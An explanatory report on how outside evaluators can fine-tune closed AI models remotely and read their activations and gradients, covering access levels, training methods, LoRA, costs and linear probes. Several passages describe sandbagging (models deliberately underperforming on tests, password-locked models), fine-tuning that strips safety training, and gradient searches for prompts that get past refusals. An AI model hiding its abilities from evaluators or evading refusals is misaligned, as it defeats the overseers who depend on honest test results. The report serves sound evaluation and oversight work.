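# Remote Fine-Tuning and Gradient Access for External AI Evaluators

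## How an outside evaluator can train a model it never holds

With remote fine-tuning access, an AI developer lets an outside evaluator train its model further without giving the evaluator a copy. The evaluator supplies example answers or a scoring program, the developer trains the model on its own computers, and the evaluator then queries the trained model over a network. A broader form of access also returns some of the numbers the model computes internally.

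The arrangement matters for closed models, which outsiders can use through a controlled interface but cannot download. External evaluators are government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, or independent organisations, such as the non-profit METR, that test models they did not build, often for dangerous abilities in areas like biology or hacking. Developers keep their models closed partly for commercial reasons and partly because anyone with a copy could train away its safeguards. Evaluators mostly work by typing prompts and reading answers, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that many get no more access than that.

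The idea is a few years old. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) proposed that developers let people use an AI system while withholding the information needed to copy it. It also suggested that users might modify a model remotely, with the developer vetting each proposed change. In November 2023, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed secure methods to fine-tune systems with sensitive data as one possible tool its new institute might build, but did not commit to building it. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung et al., 2023) went further, calling fine-tuning necessary for testers to understand the full range of what a model can do.

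### Weights, gradients and checkpoints

A language model is a very large calculation with adjustable constants. The constants are its weights, and whoever has the file of weights has, for practical purposes, the model. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training compares those probabilities with the token that ought to have come next. The loss measures the error, usually as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token: about 1.39 if the model gave it one chance in four, 0.69 if one chance in two. The gradient of the loss lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. Training repeats one step many times:

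new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient of the loss

The learning rate is a small number that sets the step size. The same mathematics also gives gradients of other scores, and gradients with respect to the model's inputs or internal states instead of its weights.

Fine-tuning applies this procedure to a finished model, using a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks. It doesn't have to change every weight. Microsoft's hosted service uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter. Suppose one layer has a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, or nearly 16.8 million numbers. A LoRA adapter of rank 16 consists of two thin grids, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, whose product the model adds to the original grid. The adapter has 131,072 numbers, under 1 per cent of the full grid. A checkpoint is a saved version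 of the weights, with or without an adapter, and a tuned checkpoint is one that fine-tuning has produced.

Activations are the numbers a model computes as it turns an input into an output. Unlike the weights, they change with every prompt. A probe is a small classifier trained on activations, for instance to detect whether the model represents a statement as false.

A helpful-only model is a model the developer has trained to follow instructions without the usual refusals. An evaluator who receives one still only prompts it, because the developer did the training.

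Charnock and colleagues sort access into levels. Black-box access covers prompts and outputs. Grey-box access adds some internals or training on the evaluator's own data, so an ordinary fine-tuning job is grey-box access. White-box access extends to full activations, gradients and training with a loss function the evaluator chooses. These labels are not yet standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) classes custom fine-tuning as "outside-the-box" access, together with access to training data, source code and company documents.

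### Why prompting may not be enough

A test score depends on the prompt as well as the model, so a low score doesn't always mean the model lacks the capability. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good responses across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A prompt that supplies the ability itself, such as a French–English dictionary pasted into a translation test, doesn't count as reasonable. An evaluator who has failed to find such a prompt has not shown that none exists. With training, the evaluator provides examples of the right behaviour instead of searching for the right prompt, and the gradient determines how to change the model. Training is one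 form of elicitation, which means bringing out a model's best performance on a task.

Refusals are the most obvious obstacle to that work. If a model declines to answer a question about pathogens, the evaluator can't tell how much it knows about them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites several experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. A helpful-only model avoids refusals with no effort from the evaluator, yet the AI Security Institute, in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, asks developers for both a helpful-only model and fine-tuning access. Having both is useful because, as Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) warn in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, training against refusals may remove only the explicit ones and leave a model that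 answers badly.

A model with the relevant chemistry knowledge may still fail a test that requires a specific format, such as a structured table, a particular sequence of tool commands, or an answer without commentary. Training on a few dozen worked examples can teach it the format. The AI Security Institute's elicitation methods include training on question-and-answer sets from the field being tested.

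Evaluators may also need fine-tuning to counter sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance by a model on a test. Prompting is not a reliable fix, because a model that is hiding an ability can keep hiding it whatever the prompt. Taylor and colleagues built models that did badly on chosen tests unless the prompt contained a password, then gave them to a second team that did not know which models were sandbagging. Prompting did not reliably restore the hidden performance, but training on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored it in every sandbagging model. The result is encouraging, though the researchers caution that models locked on purpose may be easier to unlock than models that come to sandbag without being trained to.

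The last reason to fine-tune is that fine-tuning can itself be part of the threat. Some users can train a model themselves, so an evaluator has to do the same to find out what they could achieve. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights it published in 2025. The company fine-tuned the model as an attacker might, to see whether the model could reach the level that its safety policy calls "High" in biology and chemistry or in hacking.

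A closed model faces the same threat if its developer sells fine-tuning to customers, or if someone steals the weights. Stanford's AI policy and research institute, HAI, lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon as companies that offer customer fine-tuning or have announced it. But according to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company closed self-serve fine-tuning to organisations new to it on 7 May 2026 and will accept no new jobs from existing customers after 6 January 2027. The risk of a malicious customer is therefore becoming a weaker reason to fine-tune OpenAI's closed models in an evaluation, but the risk of theft is as strong a reason as before. An evaluator also can't get fine-tuning access by signing up as a new customer, and will need its own arrangement with OpenAI.

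### One job from start to finish

A hosted training job is a training run that the evaluator specifies and the developer carries out on its own servers, where the weights stay. OpenAI and Microsoft have published manuals that explain how their commercial versions work. An evaluation adds an agreement at the beginning, and a report and a deletion at the end.

| Step | Who controls it | What the evaluator sees | What the developer sees |
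|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on scope | Both, but the developer can decline | The terms and the model versions on offer | The purpose of the test |
| Upload | Evaluator | Its own data or scoring program | The same files, unless the agreement limits who may open them |
| Screening | Developer | A pass, or a failure with its category | The screening results |
| Queueing and training | Developer, using the evaluator's settings | Job status and loss figures | Everything, including weights and gradients |
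| Saving the checkpoint | Developer | A name for the tuned model | The weights themselves |
| Querying | Evaluator, within the developer's limits | The answers | Questions and answers, unless it has agreed not to log them |
| Reporting | Evaluator, within any confidentiality terms | Its full results | Whatever the evaluator shares |
| Deletion | Developer | The name stops working | Whether the file is gone |

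Suppose a government institute wants to know how well a closed model can diagnose mistakes in a hazardous laboratory procedure. The institute and the developer must first agree on which version of the model to fine-tune, how many fine-tuning jobs the institute may run, how long it has, and who may read its data. The AI Security Institute writes and approves its methods before it receives a model, since it has little time afterwards, and it wants guarantees that the developer will not log its tests. Technical help is also worth negotiating, since Casper and colleagues note that finding good settings for a fine-tuning run can take weeks of trial and error, which an evaluator can avoid if the developer shares its own settings.

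The institute now prepares a file of examples, each containing a question and the answer it wants the model to give. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide sets a minimum of ten examples and recommends starting with fifty good ones. To start the job, the institute submits a request specifying the base model, the file and the training method. It can also choose the learning rate, the number of examples per update, and the number of epochs, or passes through the file. It keeps its test questions out of the file because a model trained on them can score well from memory.

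When the institute can recognise a good diagnosis but cannot write enough of them, it uploads a grader, a program that scores answers. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide describes how the platform samples several answers from the model for each question, runs the grader on them, and adjusts the weights towards the answers that scored higher. A badly written grader would train the model towards the wrong answers, so the institute can test it first. OpenAI's *Fine Tuning* reference includes commands for validating and running a grader separately from any training job.

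Screening is the part of the commercial template that suits an evaluation least. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two checks. Before the run, an automatic filter reads the training data and stops the job if it finds too much violent, sexual, hateful or self-harm content. After the run, a second system holds simulated conversations with the tuned model and bars it from use if it produces such content too often. OpenAI assesses the tuned model in thirteen categories, including advice on illicit acts, and blocks a model that fails too many examples in any of them. These checks are sensible for ordinary customers, but they would probably block the institute's job, which is meant to produce a model that answers questions about hazardous procedures. The developer therefore has to switch the checks off or raise their thresholds for the institute, which is why Charnock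 and colleagues list "unfiltered fine-tuning" as a separate form of access.

Once the files pass, the job waits for free hardware and then runs. OpenAI's *Jobs* reference lists the statuses in order as validating files, queued, running, and finally succeeded, failed or cancelled. The institute can pause, resume or cancel the run remotely, and can read the loss on the training examples and on a separate validation set. If the training loss keeps falling while the validation loss rises, the model is memorising the file and learning little that carries over to new questions.

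OpenAI's service saves a checkpoint after each epoch and keeps the last three, so the institute can go back to a version from before the memorising began. The institute receives the tuned model's name but never its weights. It uses the name to send the model test questions, as it would with any other model, then sends the same questions to the untuned model and compares the scores.

The report goes to the developer and, depending on the terms, perhaps to ministers or the public. An evaluator that expects to test the same company again has to decide how much to include. The AI Security Institute, for example, wants to give developers enough detail to trust and act on its results without revealing its full testing method.

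The tuned checkpoint may be more dangerous than the model the developer started with, a possibility the AI Security Institute acknowledges in its own work. On OpenAI's commercial service, a tuned model stays usable until the company retires the base model, which could be far too long here. The agreement should therefore set an early deletion date. The institute can check that requests to the tuned model's name fail, but it has to trust the developer that no copy of the file survives.

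### Arrangements that resemble hosted training

If the evaluator downloads the weights, it can train the model however and as often as it likes, with nobody watching. The developer also loses control of the weights for good because, as Shevlane observes, it cannot take back information it has shared, and the recipient can easily pass it on. If the evaluator trains the model through a hosted job instead, the developer can end its access by closing the account.

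Working on the developer's premises is an option between the two. Casper and colleagues describe secure research environments where auditors would have unrestricted access to a model's internals inside the developer's facilities, and they compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency's on-site inspections of nuclear plants. The weights stay in the building, and the evaluator works on them directly without being limited to a preset list of operations. However, the evaluator has to travel to the site and follow the developer's security rules.

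Hosted training is most easily confused with an arrangement in which the developer runs the experiment and an outsider comments on it. In the gpt-oss fine-tuning, for example, OpenAI designed and ran the experiment, while METR (2025) reviewed the methodology and results and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI limited the recommendations to ones that met certain conditions, including that the company could carry them out in 14 business days with data it could obtain. OpenAI says it chose a review because of the resources the training required.

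In a hosted training job, the evaluator specifies the training, and it matters little who starts the run. For example, an evaluator could send its data and settings to an engineer at the company, who starts the run by hand and returns a name to query. This is slow, but it is still a hosted training job. If the engineer instead chooses the data and returns only a score, the evaluator has a report from the developer, even if it asked for one. Shevlane proposes a similar arrangement for inspecting a model, in which a researcher uploads an analysis tool and the developer runs it on the model and sends back the results.

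## Training operations a developer can offer

A developer can offer several kinds of hosted training, ranging from simple jobs in which the evaluator supplies examples and the developer's software does the rest to flexible ones in which the evaluator directs every training step. The more flexible operations let evaluators answer questions that they can't answer with the simpler ones. The institute from the earlier example, which is testing how well a model diagnoses laboratory mistakes, might use any of them.

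### Training on examples and preferences

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce answers that the evaluator has uploaded. The standard loss appears in Thinking Machines Lab's *Loss Functions*, a manual page for Tinker, the training service of a US company that OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati founded:

L(θ) = − Σ wₜ log p_θ(xₜ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, xₜ for the token at position t, and p_θ(xₜ) for the probability the model gives that token, given the tokens before it. The factor wₜ is 1 for tokens in the answer and 0 for tokens in the question, so the model learns to write only the answers. If an answer has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the loss is 0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22 = 2.30. Training lowers the loss by making the whole answer more probable.

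The evaluator chooses the examples and a few settings, such as the learning rate, while the loss formula and update procedure stay fixed. The institute can find out whether the model diagnoses mistakes well after training on examples of good diagnoses, which prompting alone might not show. But someone must be able to write good diagnoses, and the method can't directly discourage a particular kind of bad one.

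Preference training does have one. The evaluator uploads a question with two answers and marks one of them as better. The usual method is direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization* guide offers for text only. Microsoft points out that DPO needs no separate reward model, meaning a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. Its loss for one pair is:

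L(θ) = − log σ( β [ log (p_θ(better) / p₀(better)) − log (p_θ(worse) / p₀(worse)) ] )

The probabilities p₀ come from the model before training, σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how closely the trained model must stay to the original. When training starts, p_θ equals p₀, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls only if the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one.

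Suppose the institute's model tends to reply with safe generalities ("check that all equipment is clean"). The institute can pair each vague reply with a specific diagnosis of similar length and tone, so that the two differ mainly in vagueness. If scores jump after training on these pairs, the vague replies were hiding some of the model's ability. The evaluator chooses the pairs but can't change the training formula, and every answer the model learns from must exist before training begins.

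### Reinforcement learning with the evaluator's grader

In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, and the evaluator's grader scores them. The aim is to maximise

J(θ) = E[A(x)], with x drawn from p_θ

which is the average of A(x) over the answers x that the model currently produces. A(x) is the advantage, or how much better an answer scored than expected. A common choice is the answer's score minus the average score of all the answers sampled for the same question. If the model tries a question four times and succeeds once, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the advantages are 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. Training makes the successful answer more likely and the others less so.

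If all four attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Reinforcement learning therefore works best on tasks the model already sometimes completes. If performance doesn't improve, the reason may only be that no attempt earned a reward, and the institute should try some supervised fine-tuning first.

The copy of the model that writes the answers can differ slightly from the copy in training, so Tinker multiplies the advantage by p_θ(x)/q(x), where p_θ is the probability under the copy in training and q is the probability under the copy that wrote the answer. One of its built-in methods, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), also limits that ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2 when calculating each token's contribution. Once a token from a good answer has become more than 1.2 times as probable as when the model wrote it, PPO stops using that token to raise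 its probability further. This prevents a few lucky answers from changing the model too much at once.

The evaluator chooses the questions and the grader, but commercial platforms fix the learning algorithm. If the evaluator trains the model on supervised or preference data, it mostly learns how well the model can imitate the evaluator's own experts. Using a grader also lets it test whether the model finds a diagnosis that none of those experts would have written, provided the grader can recognise that diagnosis as correct.

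### Custom losses and single training steps

When none of the standard loss formulas measures the right thing, an evaluator can write its own, called a custom loss function. Thinking Machines Lab's *Custom Loss Functions* gives an example for multiple-choice questions, in which only the four answer letters count.

Suppose the right answer to a multiple-choice question is B, and the model gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.01 as its next token. The other 90 per cent goes to words that might start a sentence. The ordinary loss is −log 0.03 = 3.51. The custom loss first rescales the four letters' probabilities to add up to 1, which gives B a probability of 0.3 and a loss of 1.20. The difference of 2.30 comes entirely from the model's tendency to answer with something other than a bare letter. The custom loss therefore lets an evaluator train the model's choice of answer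 without training its format, which supervised fine-tuning can't do as cleanly.

An evaluator could also add a penalty for changing the model's answers to unrelated questions, to reduce the chance that a higher score comes from a general disturbance of the model. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, also count freezing chosen parts of the model as custom-loss training. Tinker's version is narrower. Its custom losses can use only the log-probabilities that the model gives to tokens. For a similar interface, Fireworks AI's *Custom train step* manual warns about losses that don't depend on these log-probabilities. An evaluator who wants to penalise a pattern in the activations needs a loss that can use more than log-probabilities.

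The widest operation hands over the training loop. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026), the service rests on four calls that a user's program can make in whatever order it likes:

- `sample` makes the model write text.
- `forward_backward` runs the model on some data (the forward pass), then works back from the loss to the gradient (the backward pass).
- `optim_step` uses the gradient to update the weights.
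- `save_state` stores the result.

The evaluator's program runs on an ordinary computer and decides after every call what to do next. The institute could test the model on twenty questions after each update to find when its diagnoses improve. This would show how little training an attacker needs, which one checkpoint per epoch would show only roughly. The institute could also switch from training on worked examples to training with a grader halfway through, or let the model carry out a long task with tools on the institute's own machines and send back only the transcript and the advantages. The evaluator can still use only the base models and adapter types that the developer supports. The `forward_backward` call returns the loss and log-probabilities, while the gradient stays on the server. Sending gradients to the evaluator is a separate kind of access.

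### What an adapter can learn

All of these operations can train either the full set of weights or an adapter. For a hosted service an adapter is much the cheaper option, and Tinker uses LoRA. If W is one of the model's original grids of weights, LoRA replaces it with

W′ = W + BA

where B and A are the adapter's two thin grids. For a W of 8,192 by 8,192, or about 67.1 million numbers, a rank-16 adapter has 2 × 8,192 × 16 = 262,144 numbers, or 0.39 per cent as many. In a grid of half that width the share would be twice as large, so the saving grows with the size of the grid. B normally starts at zero, so the model's behaviour is unchanged until the first update.

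In exchange for this saving, BA can change the grid's output in at most 16 independent directions, however long the training lasts, while full training could use all 8,192. Sixteen is enough for many jobs, such as teaching a model to stop refusing or to put its answer in a table, because these mostly redirect abilities the model already has. An adapter is more likely to fall short when the training data contains a lot that the model doesn't know, such as a large technical literature, or when the service attaches adapters to only some of the model's layers.

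*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman and colleagues, 2024) found that LoRA at typical ranks fell well short of full training on programming and mathematics, though it did less damage to the model's other abilities. The changes made by full training had a rank 10 to 100 times higher than usual LoRA settings allow. *LoRA Without Regret* (Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) found that LoRA with adapters on every layer matched full training on small and medium-sized datasets, and in reinforcement learning it did so even at very low ranks. It fell behind when the dataset was too large for the adapter. Thinking Machines Lab sells LoRA training, but its finding doesn't really conflict with the earlier one, since Biderman and colleagues used some very large datasets.

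QLoRA, a variant of LoRA, saves memory by storing the frozen weights at lower numerical precision. The University of Virginia's *A Lesson Module for Graduate AI Agents Course* rates its quality slightly below LoRA's.

An adapter is probably good enough for a typical elicitation job of a few hundred examples. But if the institute wants to know what a well-funded attacker could achieve with a stolen copy of the model and a library of specialist texts, it should ask for a higher rank, because a failed rank-16 run is weak evidence that the attacker would fail too. At rank 256, the adapter for the same grid would have about 4.2 million numbers, still only 6.25 per cent of the full grid.

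### Grey-box or white-box?

The taxonomy from Charnock and colleagues sorts some of these operations by how deeply they reach into the model.

| Level | What the evaluator can see or change | Training |
|---|---|---|
| No access before release | Only the public product, once it is out | None |
| Black-box | Answers and raw reasoning, including from earlier checkpoints and a helpful-only model; safety filters on or off | None |
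| Grey-box | Log-probabilities, logits, input embeddings, some activations and safety-filter responses; choice of sampling algorithm | Unfiltered fine-tuning on custom data |
| White-box | Full access to activations, gradients and logits, with the ability to change them; direct testing of safety filters | Fine-tuning with a custom loss function |

(Logits are the raw scores that the model converts into token probabilities, and input embeddings are the lists of numbers that represent the prompt's tokens inside the model.)

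Preference training and reinforcement learning don't appear in the table. Preference training fits easily under grey-box access, because the evaluator supplies data and the developer keeps control of the loss. Reinforcement learning is a less clear fit, because the evaluator's grader determines what the model is rewarded for, which is a large part of specifying a loss.

The way Tinker's custom losses work makes them an even harder case. The server sends the evaluator the log-probabilities of the relevant tokens, and the evaluator's computer calculates the loss, so the formula never reaches the server. The computer also calculates the rate at which the loss changes with each log-probability. In the multiple-choice example, those rates are 0.2 for A, −0.7 for B, 0.4 for C and 0.1 for D. The computer returns these four numbers, and the server runs an ordinary supervised step with the signs reversed,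 giving B a weight of 0.7 and the other letters negative weights. By the chain rule of calculus, the result is exactly the gradient of the evaluator's loss.

The evaluator has therefore trained with a custom loss, which counts as white-box access in the table. But it received only log-probabilities and requested only supervised training with unusual weights, both of which look like grey-box access. Some reinforcement learning interfaces also let an evaluator train with a custom loss this way. If the evaluator can set a separate advantage for each token, and the copy of the model that writes the answers matches the copy being trained, the advantages have the same effect as the weights.

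The distinction between custom data and custom losses holds for a service where the evaluator uploads a file and waits. The log-probabilities change after every update, so the evaluator would need fresh ones at each step, as well as permission to use negative and fractional weights. Once a service allows both, the distinction matters little. It would be more useful to separate losses that depend only on the model's output probabilities from losses that depend on its activations. Charnock and colleagues worry about white-box access mainly because activations and gradients could help someone reconstruct parts of the model, and Tinker's method returns neither. A developer could therefore offer losses based only on output probabilities at the middle of their three proposed access levels, which they consider "clearly within reach" for frontier companies today, rather than only at the top level.

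### What researchers asked for

Some evaluators don't need the widest operation. To find out what outside researchers need, Bucknall and Trager reviewed 66 AI safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers. They divided fine-tuning into supervised, custom-loss and reinforcement learning, and recorded which papers used each.

Researchers' needs varied a lot by field. Almost three-quarters of the papers on alignment, meaning work to make models behave as users want, involved fine-tuning a model. None of those 19 papers relied on a developer's remote interface; the researchers used models their own organisation had built or ones they could download. Evaluation papers mostly required only sampling answers, and they made up five of the six papers that relied entirely on a remote interface. Some interviewees also wanted fine-tuning for evaluations, because certain abilities appear only after it.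 One researcher studying how models behave after fine-tuning said there was basically no project without a practical way to fine-tune them.

Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers offer at least supervised fine-tuning, with more flexible training for trusted researchers who can show they need it. They also asked developers to explain how their fine-tuning procedure works, so that researchers can compare its effects on different models. They thought this fairly safe to disclose because it describes the added training, not how the developer built the original model. Evaluators need this information because they can't tell how much a failure should count without knowing, for example, whether their fine-tuning job used rank 8 or rank 256.

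The study is better evidence for the minimum than for an upper limit. The researchers collected the papers in April 2023, only 15 of them were about evaluation, and evaluators still had many simple tests left to run then. Bucknall and Trager expected sampling to become less adequate as models improved.

### Services that already exist

Most of these operations are already for sale, though rarely for the newest closed models. OpenAI's platform offers the three narrower ones. Its guides list supervised fine-tuning for three GPT-4.1 models and reinforcement fine-tuning only for o4-mini, with no GPT-5 or GPT-6 model listed for either.

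Even this short list is misleading, because OpenAI is closing the platform. According to OpenAI, since July 2026 existing customers have been able to start new jobs only if they had used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini shut down on 14 January 2027, along with their tuned versions, so a model tuned on 5 January will be available for nine days. o4-mini has probably been shut down already, since a customer in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* said it was due to shut down later in 2026, and it is missing from OpenAI's current list of coming retirements. If so, no model is left for reinforcement fine-tuning.

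Microsoft sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models through its own cloud. For preference training, its *Fine tuning overview* lists GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 family, which are the same generation. These OpenAI guides describe no way for an evaluator to train a closed model from the current frontier.

The wider operations are available mainly for open models. Tinker launched in October 2025 with 14 models and has since added more than 20, ranging from 4 billion to a trillion parameters (weights). Fireworks AI accepts the same calls, and Together AI's *Together Post-Training* likewise lets customers write the training loop while the company runs the hardware. An evaluator doesn't strictly need these services, since it can download an open model and train it itself, but they show that the software works on very large models with many users at once.

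Tinker also briefly offered a model with closed weights. On 5 November 2026, Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) announced that customers could fine-tune the model immediately. The company intended to publish the weights a week later, after outside testers had finished their safety work. This was part of the staged approach in the company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), which treats the release of weights as irreversible. So a developer can provide step-by-step training on a new model without handing over the weights. It is less certain that the same set-up is secure enough for a model that will stay closed, because a company about to publish its weights has much less to lose from a leak.

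### What it would take to serve evaluators

Computing power is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Inkling 2 Small has 594 billion weights but uses only 17 billion of them for any one token. As a rule of thumb, a forward pass takes two operations per active weight for each token, and the backward pass takes about as many again when training an adapter. If the institute uploads 1,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each and trains for three epochs, the run processes 3 million tokens and takes about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations. A chip sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish in under nine minutes. In practice the developer needs many chips just to hold the model in memory, but only briefly.

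Reinforcement learning takes much more computation. A run of 100 updates, each using 64 questions with eight answers of 5,000 tokens, involves 256 million tokens, about 85 times as many, and the model has to generate them all before it can be trained on them. Custom losses also add computation. Thinking Machines Lab says a step with a custom loss takes 1.5 times the computation of a standard step, because of the extra forward pass, and up to three times as long.

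Fine-tuning a model of 4 billion parameters cost $426 in a demonstration described by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 in *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026). Inkling 2 Small acted as the engineer, preparing the data, comparing training recipes and correcting its own mistakes. The work took 4 hours and 17 minutes and cut the smaller model's prediction error on new data by about 15 per cent. A frontier model would cost far more to tune, but a modest supervised job should still be a small expense for a company that trains such models.

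Adapters greatly reduce how much a developer has to store and load. If the institute fully trains ten versions of a model the size of Inkling 2 Small, the developer has to store ten sets of 594 billion numbers and load a complete set whenever the institute wants to test one. If the institute instead trains adapters that are 0.39 per cent of the model's size, each version adds about 2.3 billion numbers to a single shared copy. A developer that can't yet train and serve adapters for its newest model may find evaluator access expensive for that reason alone.

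Engineering is probably the larger cost. Thinking Machines Lab describes a year of work on scheduling, recovery from failures, faster adapter training and moving capacity between models as demand changes. An evaluation service could be simpler, since it might have three users instead of thousands, but it would have to support a new model before release, when the developer's engineers are busiest. A company with a healthy fine-tuning business can adapt tools it already maintains, while one that is closing that business, as OpenAI is, may have to keep a team maintaining those tools just for evaluators.

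Some of the remaining changes involve policy more than engineering. The developer would have to lift its usual screening of training data, offer both the helpful-only model and the ordinary one as starting points, and state the adapter's rank and placement. It would also need to keep the tested version available long enough for the evaluator to repeat a surprising result. For access controls, developers can use Tinker as an example, since it already has audit logs and can restrict each project's data to named members. Running custom losses on the evaluator's computer also spares the developer from executing an outsider's code next to its weights.

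Staff time is harder to find. Charnock and colleagues note that a company may have few people experienced with the necessary safeguards, and those people may be busy with other work. They suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and following shared standards so that the two sides spend less time negotiating terms. Bucknall and Trager add that a developer may not build even an affordable service if it sees too little benefit from what outsiders find.

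## Activations, probes and gradients through a remote interface

Suppose the institute has fine-tuned the model and it still diagnoses laboratory mistakes badly. The institute can't tell from the answers alone whether the model lacks the knowledge or has recognised the questions as a test and deliberately underperformed. Studying the model's activations, the numbers produced partway through its calculation, might help. An evaluator can do this while the weights stay on the developer's server, but only if the interface lets the evaluator copy or change those numbers. Ordinary prompting and training services like Tinker don't allow this.

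### Reading, steering and two kinds of gradient

People who ask for access to a model's internals may want any of four things, and a developer can treat each as a separate request. In Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, for example, each of the 80 layers outputs 8,192 numbers for every token. Here, h stands for one such list of numbers, e for the input embedding of a token, and s for any score based on the model's output, such as the log-probability of a particular answer.

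| Request | What the server does | Size | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading activations | Returns h | 8,192 numbers per token and layer | Training probes |
| Steering | Replaces h with h + αv and continues the run | 8,192 numbers sent; only text need come back | Testing whether an internal pattern affects behaviour |
| Gradient with respect to activations or inputs | Returns ∂s/∂h or ∂s/∂e | 8,192 numbers per token and layer | Finding which activations or words influence the score |
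| Gradient with respect to weights | Calculates ∂L/∂W for the loss L | 67.1 million numbers for one grid of 8,192 by 8,192 | Training |

Steering can show whether a pattern in the activations affects the model's answer, which reading can't do because it leaves the run unchanged. The server adds a list of numbers v, multiplied by a strength α, to the activations and lets the run continue. For example, if v corresponds to "this is a test", an evaluator can subtract it and see whether the model's answers change.

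Activation patching is similar to steering, but it replaces h with activations from a different prompt. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two prompts, one about which city the Louvre is in and one about which city the Colosseum is in. Copying the early-layer activations for the last token of "Colosseum" into the matching position in the Louvre run changes the model's answer from Paris to Rome.

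A gradient with respect to activations predicts the effect of such changes without making them. For a small change Δh,

Δs ≈ (∂s/∂h) · Δh

If one entry of the gradient is 0.5, raising the matching activation by 0.1 raises the score by about 0.05. Patching every layer at each of 100 tokens would take 8,000 runs. Attribution patching estimates all 8,000 effects from one run on each prompt and one backward pass, but the estimates can be poor when the changes are large. Gradients with respect to the input embeddings show which words of the prompt influence the score most. They can also guide a search for a prompt that gets past a refusal.

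A hosted training job never has to return gradients with respect to weights. An evaluator would want to see them only for special purposes, such as comparing how two training examples would change the model. But a developer can't always withhold them while granting the other requests. If a layer multiplies its input x by a grid of weights W to give y = Wx, then

∂L/∂W = Σₜ (∂L/∂yₜ) xₜᵀ

where the sum runs over the tokens t. An evaluator who receives both xₜ and ∂L/∂yₜ can calculate the weight gradient at home. For a single token, 16,384 returned numbers determine all 67.1 million entries. A developer that wants to keep weight gradients private therefore has to avoid returning both lists for the same layer, quite apart from the risk that returned activations and gradients help someone reconstruct the weights.

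### Training a linear probe

A linear probe tests whether a weighted sum of the activations can separate two kinds of prompt. The institute wants a probe that detects when the model represents its situation as a test, so it writes 400 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contain the same laboratory question, but one presents it as an exam item and the other as a message from a technician at work. The institute labels the exam version y = 1 and the technician's version y = 0, and sets 100 pairs aside. It then runs every prompt through the model once and records h at one layer, usually at the last token, because by then the model has processed the whole prompt.

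With the other 300 pairs it fits a logistic classifier:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here w contains one number for each activation, b is a constant, and σ is the same function that appears in the preference-training loss. The result p is the estimated probability that the prompt is the exam version. Fitting means choosing w and b to minimise

−(1/n) Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ] + λ‖w‖²

over the n training prompts. The first part is the usual loss for a yes-or-no prediction, and the second penalises large entries in w. To take a case with only two activations, let h = (2, 1), w = (0.8, −0.5) and b = −0.4. Then w · h + b = 0.7 and p = 0.67, and if the prompt is indeed the exam version, it contributes a loss of 0.40.

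The penalty matters because 600 prompts are few compared with 8,193 adjustable numbers. Some choice of w will almost certainly separate the training prompts perfectly, even if the institute labelled them by tossing a coin. A perfect training score is therefore not evidence that the probe works, and the institute has to test it on the 100 pairs set aside. Researchers usually report the AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

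The institute should also test the probe on prompts it didn't write, such as published benchmark questions and real user queries, because all 400 pairs share its habits of phrasing. If it tries all 80 layers and keeps the best, it needs a separate set of prompts to choose the layer, since the best of 80 will look good partly by luck.

The mean-difference probe is simpler because it needs no fitting. It sets w to the average of h over the positive examples minus the average over the negative ones. It ignores how much each activation varies within a group, but it has far less capacity to memorise the training prompts.

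### Fitting on the server or on the evaluator's computer

The institute could ask for the activations and fit the probe itself, or send its prompts, labels and fitting program to the developer and receive only the finished probe. The activations for a modest probe are small enough to send easily. At two bytes per number, activations from one layer and one token for all 800 prompts take up 13 megabytes. Activations from every token of 500-token prompts at all 80 layers would take up 524 gigabytes and need nearly two and a half hours to transfer at 60 megabytes a second.

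An institute that holds the activations can try other classifiers, find mislabelled prompts and repeat the analysis without asking the developer to run anything. The developer never sees the labels, though it may guess them from the prompts. It also cannot control what else the institute calculates.

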